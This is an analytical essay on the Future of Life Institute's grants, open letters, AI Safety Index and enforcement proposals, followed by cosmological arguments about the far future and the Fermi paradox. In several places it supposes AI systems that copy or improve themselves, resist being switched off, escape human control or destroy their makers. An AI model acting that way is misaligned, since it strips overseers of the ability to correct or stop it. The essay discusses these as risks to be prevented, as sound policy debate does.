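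Soares called the Puerto Rico conference the turning point, and wrote that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. The contrast with Asilomar and the list of grantees both support his view. Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, received $200,000 to study how an AI system can act cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee. Francesca Rossi, the president of the main international AI conference, received $275,000 and said the programme filled a gap in research funding. A young researcher who wanted to work on safety in 2016 could point to both of them, which nobody could have done in 2009.

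There is also good evidence that attitudes were already changing. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) describes signs of rising interest in 2014, the year of Bostrom's book and Hawking's first warnings, and before the conference MIRI had planned to hire more researchers. Stanford had recently announced a hundred-year study of AI, whose framing document listed loss of control among its topics. Even the sceptics at Asilomar had agreed that more research on the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and the 2015 letter asked for little more than that.

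FLI sometimes claimed too much credit. Its annual report lists the first AAAI workshop on AI and ethics among the results of the Puerto Rico conference, and dates it to the spring. But Conn's review puts the AAAI meeting in January, the same month as the conference. The workshop had its own organiser, Toby Walsh, who could hardly have arranged the event and its published papers in three weeks.

The biggest cause was probably progress in AI itself, which made warnings about powerful machines easier to take seriously. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2015), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, asked why all this was happening now and began his answer with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. After years of slow progress, computers were suddenly getting much better at recognising images and speech. Russell told The New Yorker that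 nearly everyone he spoke to had seen progress they didn't expect.

So FLI probably sped up the change, though it did not start it. Interest was growing in several places at once, and within two weeks the conference had given the people interested a common text, a list of problems and a famous donor. The grants were less important to this change because they came six months later, when the letter already had thousands of signatures. But they helped people like Christiano and Grace, who had few other places to apply for funding.

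The grants also largely left out deep learning, the technology that was driving the change. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. That project, a $121,642 study by Fuxin Li, examined how to tell when such a network will be wrong. Open Philanthropy noticed the gap at the time and suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. Years later, it recommended $15.7 million for alignment research on deep learning alone, more than twice what FLI had given to all 37 projects.

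## Open letters and campaigns from the Asilomar Principles to a ban on superintelligence

In 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for research, worded mildly enough that people who doubted the danger could sign it. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Over those ten years, AI companies improved their systems far faster than anyone learned to control them, and FLI's founders stopped relying on the companies' goodwill.

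### Principles, a pledge and a pause

FLI held its second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, the site of the sceptical 2009 meeting. Participants voted on draft principles, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Most concerned fairly uncontroversial matters such as privacy and sharing the benefits of AI. A few went further than the 2015 letter. One named existential risks and called for planning in proportion to them, and another called for strict control of systems that improve themselves. Hawking and Musk signed, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

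Requiring 90 per cent agreement favours principles that involve no sacrifice. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid skimping on safety, but it didn't specify anything they had to give up, and DeepMind and OpenAI went on to compete hard. California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's history, but the resolution was not binding on any company.

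The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons required more of its signatories, who promised not to help develop, make, trade or use weapons that kill without a human decision. More than 5,000 people and organisations have signed, including DeepMind and its founders. FLI had already drawn attention to the issue with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about swarms of tiny killer drones. By FLI's count, the film has had over 100 million views.

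No treaty bans such weapons, and AI companies have since moved closer to the armed forces. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. This doesn't show that DeepMind broke its pledge, because a person may still make the final decision. But that can be a weak safeguard. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use stayed within the company's limits because a human had made the decision.

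In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI asked AI companies for the first time to halt some of their work. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signers, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. Bengio and Russell also signed, and the total later passed 30,000.

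No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all later released stronger systems, and Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

### What the critics of the 2023 letter said

Some of the early signatures were fake, including those briefly listed for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, who rejected the letter's argument. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained that the letter had leaked on social media before its planned release and people had maliciously added names. It said it had since improved its checks, and it vouched for everyone at the top of the list. That answers most of the concern about fake signatures, because the letter's influence came from its famous signatories, but it offers less assurance about the thousands of names further down.

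As in 2015, the real signers didn't all want the same thing. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked the first hundred people on the list why they had signed. Relatively few of those who answered were mainly worried about human extinction, and many hadn't expected a pause. FLI had already said signers could disagree with parts of the letter.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, whose work on the dangers of large language models FLI had cited, made a more serious objection. They said that talk of all-powerful future machines drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice. Tegmark answered that people should take both kinds of risk seriously. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the objection in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants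 who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time for hearings and bills.

Others suspected that the letter would help established companies, or help Musk catch up with them. Tegmark replied that Musk had played no part in writing it. A six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI most, since its rivals could have used the time to catch up. It is more reasonable to suspect that licensing rules would help established companies, because small companies can't afford the lawyers that large ones can.

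### How a letter is supposed to work

In the preamble to its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, FLI said it aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. An opinion is common knowledge when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it. An engineer who wants to slow down may keep quiet for years because she assumes her colleagues would think her a crank, and they may be keeping quiet for the same reason. Campaigners rarely expect a company to obey an open letter, but a public list of respected names can break this silence all at once, giving insiders cover to speak, newspapers a story, and legislators a reason to act. The signers of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto hoped for something similar.

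There is some evidence that people did start speaking up. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but none of them had signed FLI's letter two months earlier, which called for a pause in training.

It is hard to say how much FLI's letter contributed to this. Hinton, who hadn't signed it, left Google that May to warn about AI freely, and GPT-4 had also startled many researchers. By late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, almost half of them from Anthropic, had endorsed a public statement on pacing AI development. Nearly a quarter did so anonymously, evidently because they still felt they needed protection.

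An insider can draw press coverage, as open letters do. Attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, attribute the surge to his post on X and to company chiefs' calls for a slowdown soon afterwards.

Rethink Priorities, an American research group, surveyed about 2,400 adults in the United States in spring 2023 and estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed one. Lack of public support was never the main obstacle, but those people mostly didn't vote on the issue or write to anyone about it, and politicians can safely ignore opinions that people don't act on.

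In 2023, the US Senate held hearings, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2023 actions followed FLI's letter, but they also followed the release of ChatGPT, which had brought AI to legislators' attention. FLI probably influenced the timing and vocabulary, but nobody has shown that it did more.

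By 2026, even Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one, according to the *AI Safety Index*. But each wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers found four leading companies had weakened or dropped their earlier promises to pause if their own systems became too dangerous.

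### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI's statement of 22 October 2025 is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that lasts at least until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The 2023 letter would have let training resume after six months unless somebody objected, but under the 2025 statement the burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence rather than on their critics.

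A signer writing in Asia Times called FLI's proposed prohibition on superintelligence an unequivocal global ban. According to The Daily Beast, Stuart Russell said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The wording allows both readings because FLI didn't say who would decide that a consensus existed. A few holdouts could make the prohibition permanent if every prominent expert must agree, while companies could try to recruit enough experts to lift it if a simple majority is enough.

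The statement's signers were FLI's most varied yet. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. FLI published a poll with the statement. According to figures quoted in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI until it had been proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

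Tegmark argued that such a ban is realistic because humanity has given up profitable technologies before. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he gave the example of human cloning, which people found disgusting. It became stigmatized, governments banned it, and it never became common. The example shows that profit alone doesn't make a technology inevitable, but the incentives to develop AI are more immediate. A clone takes about twenty years to grow up and gives no country a quick advantage, whereas each improvement in AI can bring a company revenue or an army an edge within months. Cloning also disgusted people from the start, while more than a billion people already use AI, so a ban on superintelligence would have to distinguish the product they like from a later version of it.

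In 2026 FLI built a political coalition around the demand. It invited about 90 people to a secret meeting in a New Orleans hotel, and the guests didn't know who else was coming. Union officials, church leaders, progressive organisers and Trump supporters attended, according to a Verge article in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The article dates the meeting to early January, but FLI dates it to 26–28 January.

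The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March with 33 principles. One repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Another would forbid systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human direction or resist being switched off. Most of the rest deal with nearer concerns, such as chatbots that foster addiction in children, AI monopolies, and executives who escape blame when their products cause harm. Over 900 people and 313 organisations have signed. FLI later brought leaders and campaigners to Washington for a one-day Pro-Human Assembly.

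The signers are a broad group, but they endorse only the "spirit" of the principles. Mustafa Suleyman signed while running Microsoft's AI division, which has a team working towards what he calls "humanist superintelligence". The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, supported the spirit but added a supplement on workers' rights. Most of the signers joined to protect children, jobs or religious life, and a government could satisfy many of them without restricting superintelligence.

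FLI's poll for the declaration has a related weakness. Of the 1,004 likely voters surveyed on 19 and 20 February, 80 per cent preferred humans in charge with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) explains that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. Few people would choose against human control when they have to give up nothing for it. A harder question would have been how much growth or how many medical advances they would give up to keep it.

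### What Aguirre would prohibit

The letters include no plan for enforcing a ban. Aguirre proposed one in *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay. He takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence", a system that acts on its own, can handle almost any task, and matches or exceeds human experts. He thinks the combination is dangerous and that each property is much safer without the other two. So he would stop companies from building systems with all three, or anything more capable.

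Regulators can't measure autonomy or intelligence directly, so Aguirre would limit computing power. He suggested capping training at 10^27 operations in total and the running of a system at 10^20 operations per second. The second cap is roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which companies were using in 2023. A computer running at that speed would reach the training cap in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months.

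Enforcement would rely on the few companies that can make advanced chips. They would build in a lock that needs a new cryptographic permission at regular intervals. Inspectors could then check where the chips were and how much work they were doing, and smuggled or misused chips would stop working when their permission expired. Aguirre would also impose strict liability on anyone who built a system with all three properties, including personal liability for executives, while developers of more limited systems would face lighter rules.

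A cap on computing power is easier to check than a cap on intelligence, but it becomes a worse measure of a system's ability as training methods improve. Suppose that each year researchers can train an equally good system with a third as much computing power as the year before. After five years, 10^27 operations would achieve what 3^5 × 10^27, or about 2.4 × 10^29, achieve today. To hold ability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap by the same factor, and eventually they would be policing ordinary computers. The cap can therefore work only temporarily, though perhaps for a long time.

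Aguirre's alternative is "tool AI", systems that lack at least one of the three properties. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but only at that task, a self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive, and a supervised assistant can discuss anything but acts only on instructions. He argues that such tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines, without anyone handing over control.

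The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools tend to turn into agents, because a person who must approve every step slows the system down, and a company that removes that person will beat one that doesn't. Events have largely supported him. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". But Branwen described what happens when companies compete, and Aguirre wants a law precisely because companies that hold back voluntarily lose. Their disagreement is about whether the United States and China could agree on such a law and trust each other to keep it.

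### Grading the companies

FLI also grades the companies that it wants governments to restrain. It published its first AI Safety Index in 2024 and the fourth edition in July 2026. FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including Russell, then gave letter grades in six areas. FLI converted the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, then averaged them within each area and averaged the area scores.

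| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column covers each company's plans and research for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine companies failed, and none scored above a D+.

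The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The four companies that didn't return the questionnaire are the four at the bottom of the table. Secrecy about safety is a fault in itself, but readers can't use the Index to tell a careless company from a careful one that publishes little. FLI admits this, and also that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. It also keeps the seven reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

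FLI is not a neutral examiner either. One of the 37 headings covers whether a company endorsed FLI's own 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another covers whether it answered FLI's questionnaire. FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but Russell received one of its largest grants in 2015, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that published a joint open letter with FLI in 2023. These ties probably changed the averages very little, but they make it easier for a company to dismiss a bad grade.

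Scores are also hard to compare over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. A year later all three scored slightly higher, even though the reviewers complained that all three had retreated from their promises to pause. A company can apparently make up for a weaker promise with fuller documents and more testing. The institute had also changed some of the headings and reviewers by then.

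### The cryptocurrency gift and the Swedish grant

FLI could afford all this because of a gift from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it Shiba Inu tokens, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him half the supply unasked. The gift was worth about $665 million at market prices, some 230 times FLI's budget for 2015. That figure overstates what FLI had to spend, because selling so many tokens would have pushed the price down. FLI's $25 million grant programme of 2021 used less than 4 per cent of the $665 million.

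The money meant that FLI didn't have to please Musk or any other donor. It also left few people outside FLI with any power over it, since FLI has no voting members and doesn't need to raise funds every year. Tegmark and Aguirre still run it, with a staff of more than 35.

In 2022 FLI gave a letter of intent, signed by Tegmark, offering $100,000 to a foundation connected with *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. The Swedish anti-racist magazine *Expo* reported this in January 2023, which drew attention to how FLI vetted its grants. Tegmark condemned Nazism and racism, and FLI said it had discovered the newspaper's views during later checks, withdrawn the offer and paid nothing. But FLI should have checked before it made the offer, and a quick look at the newspaper would have been enough.

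### "Not a safe AI company"

In November 2026 Tegmark and Aguirre publicly criticised Anthropic, although it had come first in their Index. On the 18th, the day before the company's shares began trading, they signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety had organised. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it. It also says Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that it is "not a safe AI company".

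Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises the organisers' evidence. Anthropic had presented self-improvement to investors as an advantage, had in February dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and, they allege, had lobbied to weaken safety bills. FLI added that Anthropic had disclosed in its filing for the share sale that its model Claude was writing over 90 per cent of its code. FLI also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

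The signers have very different views on AI. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, signed alongside Steven Pinker, who has spent years arguing against such fears, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. CSER's co-founder Huw Price and the physicist Sheldon Glashow also signed. All of them could sign because the statement accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy and of seeking power but doesn't ask anyone to stop building AI. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can still object to a company that profits from warning about it.

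Among people who believe in the danger, the statement exposed an old disagreement. Anthropic's founders have long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should be among those who build it. Tegmark says company heads tell him much the same in private, each convinced that only he can do it safely. The argument works only if Anthropic's rivals would have moved just as fast without the pressure of another strong competitor. FLI points to a finding by METR, the outside evaluator, that self-improvement has nearly doubled the pace of AI development, but that figure doesn't show how fast the rivals would have moved without Anthropic.

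Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improvement, four months after FLI's Index ranked it first. Both judgements can be right, because the Index also covers topics such as privacy and whistleblowing, and it gave even the best company only a C+. But they would lead a worried engineer or investor to opposite conclusions about the company. David Krueger, a computer scientist in Montreal, was one of the Index's seven reviewers and also signed the statement.

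The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic still raised over $81 billion, more than any company had raised in an initial public offering.

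## Arguments from cosmology: the reachable universe, silent skies and the far future

Tegmark, Aguirre, Hawking and Rees took most of their arguments about AI from other people, but cosmology is their own subject. It can be used to estimate how much humanity could lose by dying out, starting from the cosmic endowment, which is the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could still reach and use. Some philosophers conclude from the size of this endowment that preventing extinction should come before almost everything else. Astronomers and physicists have also tried to estimate how likely extinction is from the absence of visible aliens, our place in history and the age of the Earth.

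### How much of the universe is within reach

The space between distant galaxies is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. A spacecraft bound for a remote galaxy has to cross a gap that grows while it flies. Cosmologists simplify this by measuring every distance on today's scale. If *a*(*t*) is the size of space at time *t* relative to its size now, light covers *c*/*a*(*t*) of today's distance each year, where *c* is its ordinary speed. The furthest it can ever get is the sum of all those years:

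*D* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), from now to the infinite future.

In the standard model of cosmology, space will eventually double in size every 12 billion years. During each doubling, light will then cover half as much distance, measured at today's scale, as during the one before, so this sum approaches a limit, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … does. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, put the limit at 16.5 billion light years. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives figures that imply 16.7 billion. If space grew only in proportion to time, the sum would have no limit.

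Ord calls everything within that distance the "affectable universe". It contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars in about 20 billion galaxies, which are less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. Nothing we send will ever reach the other galaxies, although their light has reached us.

A ship that averages a fraction *f* of the speed of light gets *f* times as far as light, so the volume it can reach is multiplied by *f*³. At half the speed of light, the 20 billion galaxies become 2.5 billion. At a tenth, they become 20 million. The ship also has to keep firing its engines, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. A ship that only coasts might get half as far and reach only an eighth of the galaxies.

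Delay matters much less. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, but this shrinks the reachable volume by only one part in five billion. Humanity could wait 50 million years and lose only 1 per cent of it.

All this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe it by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. If *w* lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the reachable universe still has a limit. There is no limit if *w* stays above −1/3. If *w* stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

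Recent measurements have made the cosmological constant less certain. DESI, a survey of more than 20 million galaxies, found evidence that dark energy varies, at 3 to 4 standard deviations when combined with other data, according to *ΛCDM* (2025). The final results of another large project, the Dark Energy Survey, don't quite fit the standard model either, as Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a model in which the expansion has a 93.8 per cent probability of eventually reversing, ending in a collapse that would limit how long civilisation could last.

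That percentage depends heavily on the model and its starting assumptions, and in the version that fits the data best, the universe doesn't collapse. In an earlier analysis of DESI's first year, Gialamas and his colleagues found that leaving out 194 nearby exploding stars removed nearly all the evidence for change. The three-year data favour change even without exploding stars, so the question is open. The figure of 16.5 billion light years comes from the standard model, which may be wrong.

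### From stars to lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many human lives the stars could support. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which he took to contain 10^13 stars. He used estimates that machines powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs at most 10^17. Each star could then run 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^25 simulated human minds, and the supercluster could run 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster forfeits 10^38 lives.

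Bostrom also gave a more cautious version for readers who doubt that a computer can house a person. If 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23. Combining his assumptions with Ord's star counts shows how far the answer moves:

| Assumptions | People alive at once |
|---|---|
| Earth today | about 8 × 10^9 |
| Virgo Supercluster, biological people | 10^23 |
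| Virgo Supercluster, simulated people | 10^38 |
| The same, if a mind needs 10^20 operations per second | 10^35 |
| Affectable universe, biological people, ships near the speed of light | 10^31 to 10^33 |
| The same, with ships at a tenth of the speed of light | 10^28 to 10^30 |

The estimates differ by a factor of up to 10^15, but all are enormous. Even if only one star in a trillion were habitable, the cautious estimate would still be 10^11 people, more than ten times the present population.

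The total could also fall to zero if other assumptions are wrong. The ships have to work after millions of years in empty space. The lives have to be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption. Simulated people have to be conscious, or the 10^38 becomes zero. No other civilisation can reach the stars first, and Bostrom kept to one supercluster partly because this is harder to be sure of in a larger region.

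Tegmark covers similar topics in *Life 3.0* (2017) but focuses more on how much energy life could extract from matter. This could be more important than the number of stars. By Ord's figures, a star turns less than 0.1 per cent of its mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. Tegmark also thinks the universe has meaning only because conscious beings experience it, so the unconscious machines he fears would waste the endowment as completely as extinction would. But he doesn't want humanity to give up advanced technology, because life can't leave Earth without it.

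### Does the size of the future settle our priorities?

Large numbers don't tell anyone what to do. The argument that they should make us put extinction first needs several premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more worthwhile lives than the present.
2. Those lives matter as much as ours, and it is a loss if they never begin.
3. Extinction would prevent nearly all of them.
4. People alive now can make extinction less likely, and the benefit would last.
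5. We should choose whatever has the highest expected value, meaning the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability.

Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though his cautious estimate implies a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By Ord's figures, a ten-year pause in AI development would shrink the reachable volume by two parts in a billion. On this reasoning, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than two in a billion. A permanent ban on advanced technology, by contrast, could forfeit the whole endowment.

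Many people reject the second premise. They think we owe something to people who exist or will exist, but that nobody is wronged by never being born. Bostrom estimated that, on this view, extinction would deprive each of the six billion people alive in 2003 of about 40 years of life, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. Preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. This view can even favour developing advanced technology faster. If the technology might extend the lives of people alive today, more of them will die before it arrives for each year it is delayed.

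Campaigners against AI risk can accept this objection and still make their case if the danger is large and near. A policy that cut the chance of extinction in the next decade by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. The case then depends on the evidence about AI and no longer relies on claims about distant galaxies.

The expected value rule can favour tiny chances of enormous gains over certain large ones. Suppose someone offers a one in 10^20 chance of securing 10^38 future lives. The expected gain is 10^18 lives, so the rule ranks this offer far above certainly saving everyone on Earth. Most people would regard that as a fault in the rule. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson consider the extreme case of improbable physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects. If such scenarios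 count at full value, they outweigh even Bostrom's numbers. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that when we can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, we can often reason as if only that part existed.

A donor or engineer deciding what to do needs to know how likely their own contribution is to prevent an AI catastrophe. That probability may well be tiny even if, as people often reply, the probability of a catastrophe isn't. Someone who ignores very small probabilities can still support collective action, such as a treaty, because the whole effort may have a substantial chance of success.

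The premise that the benefit would last is also doubtful. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. It can then expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is nine if *r* is 10 per cent. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the figure to 1/*r*, or ten. The gain is one century whatever *r* is, because the risk returns to *r* in the next century. Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, has made this argument against people who believe that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

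The astronomical value returns only if the risk falls to almost nothing and stays there. Ord suggests it might, because a civilisation spread over many stars could survive the loss of any one of them, and after about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe would isolate groups of galaxies so completely that no disaster could spread between them. This argument works for asteroids and plagues but is less convincing for a hostile superintelligence, which could travel wherever people did. Ord also warns that the settlers' values might drift until they no longer pursued anything we would recognise as worthwhile.

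Finally, critics worry that numbers this large can excuse harm to people alive now, since a famine seems negligible next to 10^23 lives. A utilitarian can answer that cruelty and broken promises usually make the future worse, but that is a claim about consequences and might be false in a particular case. A firmer answer is that some acts are wrong however many people they might benefit. Bostrom addressed his conclusion mainly to utilitarians and accepted that it might not follow from views that include other principles. The danger extends beyond campaigners, since the head of an AI company who expects his product to open up the galaxies could use the same numbers to justify risking everyone's lives.

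### The Great Filter

At Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about alien civilisations: "Where are they?" The galaxy is billions of years old, and most estimates of how long a civilisation would need to settle it are around ten million years, yet we see no sign that any has done so. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox.

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) treated the silence as evidence about our own future. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads through space, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals that use tools. We have reached the eighth. No life around the billion trillion (10^21) stars in our past universe appears to have completed the ninth, so at least one step must be extremely hard. He called this obstacle the Great Filter.

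Our prospects depend on whether the filter is behind us or ahead. If one star in a million produces a civilisation like ours, then 10^15 civilisations have reached our stage, and whatever stopped all of them will probably stop us. If fewer than one star in 10^21 produces one, the silence needs no further explanation. This is why Hanson thought that finding alien life would probably be bad news. Simple life that arose independently on Mars, for example, would suggest that the early steps are easy, which makes it more likely that the filter is ahead of us.

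Life appeared on Earth within about half a billion years of the planet's cooling, but Hanson explained why this may be weak evidence that the step was easy. We could only find ourselves on a planet where every step had succeeded in time, and among such planets even a very hard step will have happened quickly. In his example, someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the two hardest would normally take 10 and 100 hours. They will almost always fail, but in the rare cases where they open all five, each of those two locks takes about a quarter of an hour on average.

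### Does uncertainty remove the paradox?

Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox arises because people use a single best guess for each factor.

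They showed this with a simplified example in which nine factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2, but nobody knows where. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a one in a billion chance of intelligent life per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^−44. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies have no civilisations. A few low draws are enough to make intelligent life very rare, and a calculation that uses only the midpoints leaves out that possibility.

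Sandberg and his colleagues then used ranges based on current science. The range for the origin of life was by far the widest, and they thought it covered at least 200 powers of ten. Before considering any searches for aliens, they found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The silence raised this to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on how much of it they counted as evidence. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe was then between 39 and 85 per cent.

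The silence lowered their estimate of how often life begins by as much as 37 powers of ten but hardly changed their estimate of how long civilisations last. If they are right, the filter is probably behind us and an empty sky is very weak evidence that we are doomed. The exact percentages depend on their judgement about the origin of life, but the main result doesn't depend on such an extreme range. Using only values that other researchers had published, they still found a 30 per cent chance of an empty galaxy before taking any search into account. Their conclusion about our future would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven powers of ten.

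Tegmark has also argued that we are probably alone. As Sandberg and colleagues describe it, he assumed that we know so little about the distance between civilisations that every power of ten is equally likely. Because we have found nobody in our galaxy, we can rule out distances below about 10^21 metres. The radius of the observable universe is only six powers of ten larger, and there is no limit to how many powers of ten lie beyond that, so our nearest neighbours are probably outside the observable universe.

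The result depends heavily on where the range stops. The chance of a neighbour within the observable universe is 6 in 79, or about 8 per cent, if distances up to 10^100 metres are possible, but a half if they stop at 10^33 metres. Sandberg and his colleagues' version is better because they base their answer on what is known about chemistry and biology.

### Could AI be the filter?

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that AI destroys civilisations before they settle other planets. Garrett, a radio astronomer at Manchester, pointed out that AI is advancing much faster than space travel, so a civilisation might face superintelligence, or a war fought with AI weapons, while still confined to one planet. He suggested that civilisations last only 100 to 200 years once they can communicate by radio. With optimistic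 values for the other factors, the Drake equation gives *N* = 0.01 × *L*, where *N* is the number of such civilisations in the galaxy at any time and *L* is that lifetime in years. The result is one or two civilisations, few enough for our telescopes to miss.

The calculation isn't specific to AI, since anything that ended civilisations within 200 years would give the same result. Garrett also acknowledged that biologists put some of the factors many powers of ten lower, and with their values the galaxy is empty even if no filter lies ahead. A filter of this kind also has to stop almost every civilisation, since, as Sandberg and his colleagues noted, the paradox would remain even if 99 per cent of them destroyed themselves.

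The main difficulty with using AI to explain the silent skies is that a superintelligent system that killed its makers would still exist. It would be much better suited to space than they were, since it could wait out a journey of thousands of years. By Omohundro's reasoning, it would seek more matter and energy for almost any goal. So a galaxy in which AI regularly destroyed its makers ought to be full of machines, and we would still have to explain why we see none.

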